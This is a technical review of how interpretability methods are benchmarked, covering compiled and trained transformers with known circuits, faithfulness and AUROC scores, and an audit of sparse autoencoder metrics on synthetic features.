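Random baselines can show that a score is too easy to get, but not that an explanation is correct. Nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary language model, so researchers also test their methods on models they have built around a chosen mechanism. If a method then reports a different mechanism, either the result is wrong or the builders overlooked an alternative.

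### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from and write to the residual stream, a list of numbers that the network keeps for each position.

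The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these layers. An operation on single positions becomes an MLP layer. An operation that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head, one of the parallel components of an attention layer. The example below calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

| Program line | What it does | Result for "x a c x" |
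|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | Marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones | First; first two; first three; all four |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Averages `is_x` over the selected positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The compiler works in six steps:

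1. It traces the program as a graph, which here runs from the tokens to `is_x` and from there, together with the positions, to `frac_prevs`.
2. It lists the values each variable can take, such as 0 and 1 for `is_x`.
3. It translates each operation separately. The first line becomes an MLP layer, and the other two become one attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers in an order that respects their dependencies, so `is_x` comes before the attention head that averages it.
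5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. It has two attention layers and two MLP layers, because the architecture has to start with attention and end with an MLP. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. A circuit for this task should contain the first MLP layer and the second attention layer, and a circuit that includes either idle layer is incorrect.

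A linear probe could also read `is_x` directly from the model's input, where one dimension is 1 exactly when the token is "x". But the network does not compute the `is_x` variable it uses until the first MLP layer, so a probe that succeeded on the input would not have found that variable.

### Why compiled weights are a limited test

Writing RASP programs by hand is slow. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) provide 121 of them with their compiled transformers. They asked language models for the programs and wrote by hand the ones the models got wrong. Each program had to pass five checks, including one that compared the compiled transformer's output with the correct output on 1,000 inputs. GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, wrote correct RASP programs for 57 of 101 test tasks, but solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP operations, and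 the longest uses 43.

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and give every variable its own axis in the residual stream, so they have no superposition. A score that compares single units with concepts would do very well on such a model, but that would be little evidence that it works on a trained one. RASP also can't express computations that only make a token more or less likely, which are common in language models. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

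Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on a compiled model is evidence against the method. This is reasonable for most methods, but as Lindner and colleagues point out, some may depend on properties that only trained models have. For example, a sparse autoencoder is designed to find many features in superposition, but a compiled model has only a few variables on separate axes.

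Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The example program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model encoded the position as a single number. Training made the model more realistic, but Lindner and colleagues no longer knew its exact mechanism.

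### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train ordinary-looking transformers to follow a chosen circuit. Their method is based on interchange interventions, in which the experimenter runs a model on one input but replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input.

Suppose the base input is "x a c x" and the source input is "x x x a". In the RASP program, replacing `is_x` with its values from the source gives 1, 1, 1, 0, so the last output changes from 1/2 to 3/4. Interchange intervention training (IIT) assigns a component of the new network to `is_x`, makes the same replacement there, and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's:

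IIT loss = Σ Loss(program with variable V replaced, network with V's component replaced)

This does not control what the other components do. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The assigned component computes that, while two spare components add 5x and −5x. The output is always right, and replacing the assigned component always has the expected effect. But replacing only one spare component changes the output, so the network has activity that the circuit leaves out.

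The stricter version, SIIT, adds a penalty for this:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(correct answer for the base input, network with a spare component replaced)

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until they passed every test of both kinds on the validation data. Components outside the circuit often affected the output in models trained with IIT alone, but had little effect in the SIIT models. The SIIT models' weights were also distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained network than those of a compiled one.

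InterpBench now contains 86 models. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, 59 of which come from TracrBench. The other follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave something to" with "Mary".

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the built-in circuits. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but setting them to zero did. They write that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but also that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to add the same constant for every input. Setting that component to zero removes the constant, which could explain the effect even if the component carries no information about the input.

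### Scoring the recovered edges

When the true circuit is known, researchers can score a method by which edges (connections between components) it finds. Suppose a model has 200 edges, 20 of which belong to the circuit, and a method returns 25 edges, 15 of them correct. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. A random choice of 25 edges would contain 2.5 correct ones on average. As with the dog unit, accuracy is a poor guide, because it is 92.5% for this method and 90% for a method that returns no edges.

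Most methods give every edge a score, so the number of edges they return depends on a cut-off. Gupta and colleagues avoid choosing one by reporting AUROC, which here is the probability that a random true edge scores higher than a random false one. They compared five methods:

- **ACDC** goes through the edges one by one and removes those whose removal barely changes the output.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** uses gradients to estimate how much replacing each edge's signal would change the output.
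- **EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the gradients over several steps between the original and the replacement.
- **Subnetwork probing (SP)** trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the output.
- **Edgewise SP** does the same for edges.

On the 16 main models, ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. Edgewise SP was a close third, significantly worse than ACDC but not than EAP-IG. ACDC also clearly beat ordinary SP, with a higher AUROC in about 74% of random pairings of their results. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that people had identified by hand, found ACDC and ordinary SP about equally good.

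EAP did poorly, perhaps partly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They found that the models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. A method that relies on a single gradient could therefore fail on InterpBench but work on an ordinary model.

### Faithfulness, when the true circuit is unknown

Precision and recall require a known circuit. For other models, researchers usually measure faithfulness, or how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

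f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer to a contrasting prompt. The empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the proposed circuit, f is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.75.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the correct answer. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so the benchmark uses two scores. Both measure f for circuits of different sizes, where k is the share of the model's edges that the circuit includes:

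CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well circuits perform the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far their behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is the best score. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD 0.5. If f were always 1, CPR would be 1 and CMD 0. The first set of circuits is better by CPR but worse by CMD.

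### Can faithfulness prefer the worse circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits with the same number of edges or components. Their main measure of faithfulness is

F = −E[D_KL(full model's output ‖ circuit's output)]

which is 0 if the two distributions over possible answers are identical and negative otherwise. They call the better circuit the one that performs better on a separate set of prompts. On most tasks, performance means how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. If circuit A agrees with the model on 97% of the prompts and circuit B on 95%, but B has the higher F, faithfulness has misranked the pair.

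The researchers ran four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. They compared two circuits only if the same method had found both for the same task. The first three columns of percentages show how often faithfulness misranked a pair of circuits, depending on what replaced the signals outside the circuit. The last column shows how much worse the chosen circuit was, on average, in the pairs that faithfulness misranked when the replacement signals came from other prompts.

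| Method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 |
| Edgewise SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 |

A random ranking would get half of the pairs wrong if there were no ties, so faithfulness is still a useful guide when the signals come from other prompts. The average losses are also small. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one changed answer moves the result by 0.33 points. Some of the circuits they call better may therefore have done better by chance.

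Geng and colleagues found larger errors in a separate experiment, where they made circuits by swapping components of published ones for others instead of using a discovery method. With signals from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 2,879 pairs from the pretrained models. In 333 of them (about 12%), the circuit it ranked higher was worse by at least 5 points. With zeros, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of the pairs on a task about comparing years, which is no better than guessing.

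The measure of which circuit is better is limited because it relies on one type of replacement. Running a circuit by itself requires replacing the signals outside it, and Geng and colleagues always used signals from other prompts. The higher rates for averages and zeros therefore partly reflect disagreement between types of replacement. In the first column, the type of replacement is the same on both sides, so the misrankings there must come from other differences, such as the prompts or the use of answers instead of full distributions. When two options are nearly tied, a small change in the distribution can flip the answer, even though a larger change elsewhere may leave it the same.

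Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to "context distortion". The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals can change what the components compute. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the error also occurred on new prompts. They restored some of the original signals outside both circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring the signals into about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

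This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect the ranking, but the 96% figure is less impressive than it seems, because with 50 attempts per pair the search may succeed just by disturbing the scores of two closely matched circuits. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would test this. If it reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would show that rankings are easy to change, not that the original signals make them more accurate.

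### Do results on built-in circuits carry over?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark allows a direct comparison because Mueller and colleagues tested the same methods on an InterpBench-style model, whose circuit is known, and on pretrained models. The results below are for the IOI task. Scores for the InterpBench-style model are AUROC (higher is better), and scores for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 are CMD (lower is better).

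| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing each edge's signal in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, with average signals as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes, which use similarity instead of interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
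| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Replacing each edge in turn did worse than random on the known circuit but had the best CMD on GPT-2. Information flow routes had the same AUROC as one version of EAP-IG but did far worse on both pretrained models. Across all ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested on these three models, AUROC on the known circuit predicted closeness to the full model fairly well for Qwen-2.5 (rank correlation of about 0.65) but not for GPT-2 (about 0).

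Part of the mismatch comes from the scores. AUROC measures whether a method finds the right edges, while CMD measures whether the resulting circuits reproduce the output. CMD also depends on the replacement signals. The benchmark uses signals from contrasting prompts, which puts the version of EAP that used average signals at a disadvantage. The correlation could therefore be low even if a method recovers the true edges equally well in both kinds of model, but nobody can check this on GPT-2 because its true circuit is unknown.

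Geng and colleagues' results also suggest that an evaluation can work well on InterpBench but be less reliable on a pretrained model. With signals from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs from the pretrained models and 8.7% from InterpBench. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the gap may not be due to pretraining itself.

#### Newer methods on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how newer methods did on the benchmark as of November 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. A combination of three EAP variants with a trained edge mask had the highest CPR on IOI, at 2.43 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen-2.5. EAP-IG with varied inputs scored 1.85 and 1.63.

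Another method used EAP-IG scores but discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen-2.5, about as good as the best earlier results. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third method, which scores whole paths through the model, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5.

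Arad and colleagues conclude that every submission matched or beat the strongest earlier methods, but the last two examples don't fit that description. The new entries also have no scores on the known circuit, so their improvements in faithfulness may not mean that they recover more of the true mechanism.

#### Finding a variable instead of a circuit

The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find the part of a model's activations that represents a particular variable. For addition, the variable is whether a 1 is carried. There is a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If the method has found the right part, replacing its value in the first problem with its value from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

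Mueller and colleagues found that a method trained to find such variables usually did best, while SAE latents were no better than the original units. On one variable for science questions in Gemma-2, the trained method's success rate averaged 88% across layers, compared with 82% for the original units and 70% for SAE latents. For the carried 1 in Gemma-2, all three averaged between 31% and 33%. Either the methods failed to find the variable, or the model could be adding without carrying. In a compiled model, the experimenter would know which explanation was right.

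### Is the built-in circuit the only correct answer?

A method that misses the built-in circuit may have found another one that works equally well. In Geng and colleagues' experiments on ten InterpBench models, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the full model on at least 99.7% of answers on average. They did better than the built-in circuit on nine tasks and equally well on the tenth. On one task, the built-in circuit reached 97.33% and the EAP-IG circuits reached 99.79%.

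The way Geng and colleagues converted the built-in circuits may explain part of this. InterpBench defines the circuits by their components, so the researchers included every edge leaving a chosen component. Some of those edges may be useless, and another circuit of the same size could include more useful ones. They also found that InterpBench's own list of edges can omit contributions that matter, so precision based on that list could count a useful edge as an error. The built-in circuit is therefore a better standard for judging which components matter than for judging which edges do.

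For ordinary models, researchers sometimes use a circuit that people worked out by hand as the standard. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that checks circuits in six ways:

- replacing the signals outside the circuit with signals from a contrasting prompt;
- removing everything outside the circuit;
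- finding the circuit again from different samples of the data;
- changing the wording or details of the prompts;
- comparing the circuit with random ones of the same size;
- testing it on a related task.

They applied the first two checks to circuits for IOI in GPT-2. They also counted how many of 15 attention heads from a well-known earlier analysis appeared in each method's top 15 components. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that uses a different path between the two inputs. CD-T traces each component's contribution to the output without using gradients.

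| Method | Faithfulness with replaced signals | Faithfulness after removal | Share of the 15 known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

EAP-GP found the most known heads and had perfect faithfulness on the first check, but only 0.22 on the second. CD-T did well on both checks but found none of the known heads. Seth and colleagues conclude that a single score can't distinguish the established circuit from an equally faithful alternative.

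The two circuits may differ less than the last column suggests. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components were MLP layers, which are not on the list of known heads, so at most three could have matched it. The faithfulness scores apply to the whole selected circuit, whose lower-ranked components may include some of the known heads. The list may also be incomplete, because people identified those heads by experiment.

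ACDC was one of the two best methods on InterpBench, so its low scores are another reason not to assume that rankings carry over between benchmarks. Seth and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to their procedure, which forced ACDC's variable number of edges into a fixed number of components. The comparison therefore shows how much a method's rank can depend on the required output format, but not that ACDC works only on small artificial models.

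### Error guarantees for adaptive testing

Most of these scores are averages over a limited number of prompts. An ordinary confidence interval assumes the researchers chose the number of tests in advance. If they check the result repeatedly and stop when it looks good, the interval is too optimistic. It is also misleading if they search for failures and then treat them as a random sample.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses both problems for scores between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of tests n, the average is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

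n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore takes 738 tests. To allow repeated checking, Asiaee divides the permitted error probability among all possible stopping points:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These values add up to δ, so the intervals hold at every stopping point at once. This makes them wider, but a second method that accounts for the variability of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

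Weighting the scores corrects the bias that deliberately searching for failures introduces into the average. Suppose 10% of possible interventions always score 0 and the rest always score 1, so the true average is 0.9. If a researcher suspects that the first kind fail and makes them 37% of the tests, the raw average falls to 0.63. Multiplying each score by the intervention's intended frequency divided by its actual frequency gives the successful tests a weight of 0.90/0.63, or 1.43, and restores the average to 0.9.

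Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2. Each circuit's score was the share of the correct behaviour restored by copying the circuit's activations from the original prompt into a run on an altered one. All the circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972, and about 100 to 120 tests were enough to establish that each was above 0.90. The guarantee thus applies to the smallest circuit as well as the largest. It limits the error in estimating a score but, as Asiaee acknowledges, it can't show that the score measures the true mechanism.

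### Planted flaws

A method might recover circuits accurately and still not help anyone find a fault in a model. Researchers can test whether it helps by planting a fault. Lindner and colleagues mention earlier experiments that made the background of images correlate with their labels, so researchers knew one cue an image classifier was likely to learn. This approach reveals only part of the model's mechanism, unlike compiling a program into a model.

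Casper and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in image classifiers. A trigger is a feature, such as a small patch, that makes the classifier give an answer the experimenter chose. They tested whether interpretability tools help people who don't know the trigger identify it. Thurnherr and Scheurer cite this work among the existing benchmarks.

This test measures usefulness more directly than edge recovery does, but it too needs a baseline. People choosing from eight possible triggers will be right 12.5% of the time by guessing, and some triggers may be easy to find without the tool. Success also doesn't require knowledge of the circuit, because a tool that generates a picture of the trigger can reveal the flaw without showing which components respond to it. A classifier may also have natural flaws besides the planted one, and a person who finds one of those would get no credit for a correct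 discovery.

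## Testing feature scores on synthetic data

Researchers can test circuit-finding methods on compiled circuits, where the correct answer is known. Testing scores for the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead requires a complete list of the features in the activations. Without one, researchers choose between SAE designs based on small score differences that may be noise or may reflect something other than quality.

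A score must be reliable and valid to guide such choices. It is reliable if the same object gets the same number when only irrelevant details change, such as the random seed. It is valid if the number tracks what researchers want to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. Researchers can check reliability on any SAE by repeating the evaluation, but to check validity directly, they have to know the true features, which nobody knows for a real language model.

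### Building activations from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with a generator that has 16,384 known features. Each feature is a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The features have no meaning, but 10,880 of them form 128 trees, which imitate hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. The most common feature has a firing probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. The generator makes each activation vector in five steps:

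1. Draw a normally distributed random number for each feature, with weak correlations between features. Feature i fires if its number exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is its firing probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The cut-off is 0.25 for a probability of 40% and 3.29 for 0.05%.
2. Give each firing feature a random strength, on average between 4 and 5.
3. Silence every feature whose parent is silent. If several children of the same parent fire, keep one at random.
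4. Multiply each child's strength by its parent's strength and divide by the parent's average strength.
5. Add up the feature directions, weighted by strength, and add a constant vector.

Step 3 removes many firings, so the generator raises the initial probabilities to compensate. If a child should fire on 1% of samples and its parent fires on 10%, the child needs a probability of about 10% in step 1, plus a little more to make up for the firings it loses to its siblings.

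About 34 features are active in an average sample. The SAE receives only the final sum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

They measure recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity:

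MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the matched pairs

Here wⱼ is the direction of latent j and dᵢ that of feature i, both of length 1. Suppose one latent matches its feature exactly and another points halfway between two perpendicular features. Their similarities are 1 and 0.71, so the MCC is 0.85. Random latents would score above zero, because a random direction in this space typically has a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of the 16,384 features.

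The other score is each latent's F1 when its firing is used to detect its closest feature. A latent that points in exactly the right direction but fires too often has perfect similarity but low F1.

### Familiar results and a new fault

Several patterns from real language models also appear in the synthetic data. Matryoshka SAEs have the best MCC and F1 although they reconstruct the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well. Allowing more latents to be active raises recall and lowers precision.

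SAEs do worse than supervised probes on synthetic data, as they do in language models. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the best threshold for each probe but counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

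The new fault concerns matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time. They find the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on what remains. These SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their MCC and F1 fell.

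Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits the overlap between features instead of learning them, and geometry supports this. In 256 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.24 to a given vector, compared with about 0.10 in 1,536 dimensions. One step of matching pursuit therefore removes about 6% of the vector's squared length in the smaller space and 1% in the larger one, even if the directions are unrelated to the features. Korznikov and colleagues had also found good reconstruction without feature recovery, but they kept the number of dimensions fixed, so their results could not show this effect of overlap.

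The ranking of SAE types depends partly on the generator's settings. It was stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing rates or the depth of the trees. But when feature strengths varied widely, standard SAEs had the best MCC. Nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a real model. Different settings also make papers hard to compare. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the same generator without step 4, and in one experiment gives the SAE as many latents as there are features.

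### The metrics in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual set of tests for language-model SAEs and applied it to more than 200 of them. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of the tests, including one added after publication.

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How accurately a probe detects a labelled concept from the k most relevant latents, on 5 datasets |
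| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets and with more careful tuning of the probe |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far ablating N latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when it should predict profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | How much more ablating a class's N most important latents harms the probe for that class than the probes for other classes |
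| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| RAVEL | Whether exchanging latents between two inputs changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |

The causal editing test with Paris and Japan comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls success at changing the intended fact "cause", success at leaving the other facts alone "isolation", and the average of the two "disentangle". Chanin's appendix swaps the descriptions of "disentangle" and "isolation", but the reported numbers follow the original definition.

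SAEBench also measures reconstruction, feature absorption and unlearning, meaning whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous knowledge. Chanin left out absorption because it covers only one fault, and unlearning because it requires chat models.

### Scoring the same autoencoder five times

Karvonen and colleagues require every metric to be deterministic and reproducible. A fixed random seed achieves this, but it also repeats the same chance effects in every run. Chanin therefore evaluated one 65,000-latent SAE five times, changing only the seed.

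| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

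The last column applies to two SAEs with one evaluation each. If s is the standard deviation, a difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

2.776 × s × √2 ≈ 3.93s

The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.776 comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, since s was estimated from only five evaluations.

Suppose autoencoder A scores 0.094 on TPP (top 50) and autoencoder B scores 0.144. B appears to be 53% better. But the gap of 0.050 is well below 0.083, and two equally good SAEs would differ by at least this much in about one comparison out of six. If each SAE had three evaluations and the averages were the same, the formula would give a threshold of about 2.3s, or 0.048, and the gap would just pass. (The paper gives 1.6s for three evaluations and 1.0s for five, but its own formula gives 2.3s and 1.5s.)

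TPP is even less informative at its usual setting of 10 latents, where the SAE's average score was 0.025 and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04. By contrast, the average of RAVEL's cause and isolation scores had a standard deviation of only 0.001, although each score had a standard deviation of almost 0.02. If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Evaluations that changed the intended fact more often must therefore have disturbed other facts more often by nearly the same amount.

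### Following the scores through training

A score can be repeatable and still fail to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin therefore trained two groups of new SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them repeatedly during training. The first group had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs with different levels of sparsity. The second had four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each trained with three seeds.

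Most metrics rose during training in the first group, but TPP and SCR often fell. TPP declined for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were ablated, but mostly rose when fewer were. SCR also declined for all four at 50 or more latents, and for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its usual setting of 10.

The declines show that an SAE's TPP and SCR scores can fall during training while its reconstruction and most other scores improve. Chanin says they also imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but this goes too far because the trends leave out the earliest part of training. A separate test in the audit suggests the opposite. With 10 latents ablated, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics, while a trained one scored 0.046 on TPP and 0.208 on SCR.

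*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence. As training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens, TPP hardly changed and SCR went up and down. But in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched one in the 500-million-token SAE after training on 5 million tokens, compared with 29% after 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that separating classes needs relatively little data. The audit offers a less favourable explanation, that TPP is insensitive to large changes in what an SAE has learned.

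#### Telling similar autoencoders apart

The Matryoshka variants are a harder test, and closer to the comparisons that researchers make when they tune an SAE. For each metric, Chanin divided the variance in scores into differences between variants (V₁), between seeds of the same variant (V₂) and between points in the same training run (V₃):

share due to the variant = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only 7 of the 34 scores in the audit exceeded 0.20. Four are basic measures (three of reconstruction and one of the fraction of latents that ever fire). The other three are sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle.

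Even this list may be too long. The simulation treats every point in a training run as independent, although they all share a seed. A stricter test compares the variants using one average per training run. RAVEL disentangle fails this test. The share due to the variant was 0.25 and the share due to the seed was 0.26, so the F ratio is at most 2.9, below the roughly 4.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. Both sae-probes scores pass.

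Chanin also checked whether the metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 in the mixed group and 0.08 among the Matryoshka variants. Metrics can disagree without being faulty because they measure different things, as do the class selectivity indices that rank units differently. Correlations based on four SAEs are also very imprecise. But a researcher choosing between similar SAEs can't expect the metrics to rank the same one first.

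### Comparing the scores with the known features

To test whether the scores are valid, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin modeled the tests on SAEBench. Sparse probing tests whether a given feature or a combination, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is firing. TPP uses groups of four features with the same parent, and SCR uses pairs of features from different trees.

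An SAE with 4,096 latents should mainly learn the 4,096 most common features. Rarer features serve as a negative control, since a valid score should not correlate with the SAE's quality on features it has not learned. The table shows rank correlations with MCC, using 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Test | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
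|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, rare single features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does best, although it tracks MCC much less closely on rare features than on common ones. It also reaches its ceiling early. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Some of the correlation with MCC may come from sparsity, since MCC tends to rise or stay level as more latents become active, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that many evaluations correlate strongly with sparsity. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would rule this out.

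TPP doesn't track MCC at all at its usual setting. With 500 latents it does, but it correlates negatively with F1 (−0.49) and tracks MCC even better on rare features, so it seems to respond to how the SAE mixes features. TPP fell at this setting during training on the real model, so the two tests give conflicting results on whether it is usable there.

SCR correlates reasonably well with MCC at its usual setting, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect SAE often needs only one latent for the irrelevant attribute, so ablating nine more mostly removes other information. When the test ablates 500 latents, about 12% of the dictionary, better SAEs tend to score worse.

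Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC varied from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the synthetic data, and considers this too large to be sampling noise. But each new version had only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations from five items vary widely by chance. The perfect SAE's low rank is stronger evidence against SCR.

#### What these tests can't check

Automated interpretability and RAVEL have no synthetic version. Automated interpretability needs text that a language model can read and describe, but synthetic features don't come from text. RAVEL needs a language model that answers questions, so that changing the latents can change the answers. The reliability of both methods is known, but their validity can't be tested on synthetic data.

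Several metrics, including the most reliable one in the audit, can't detect when latents have the wrong decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. RAVEL disentangle fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and TPP and SCR fell to about zero. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on how the latents fire. Sparse probing can still track MCC in the synthetic SAEs, even though MCC depends only on directions, because ordinary training improves firing and directions together.

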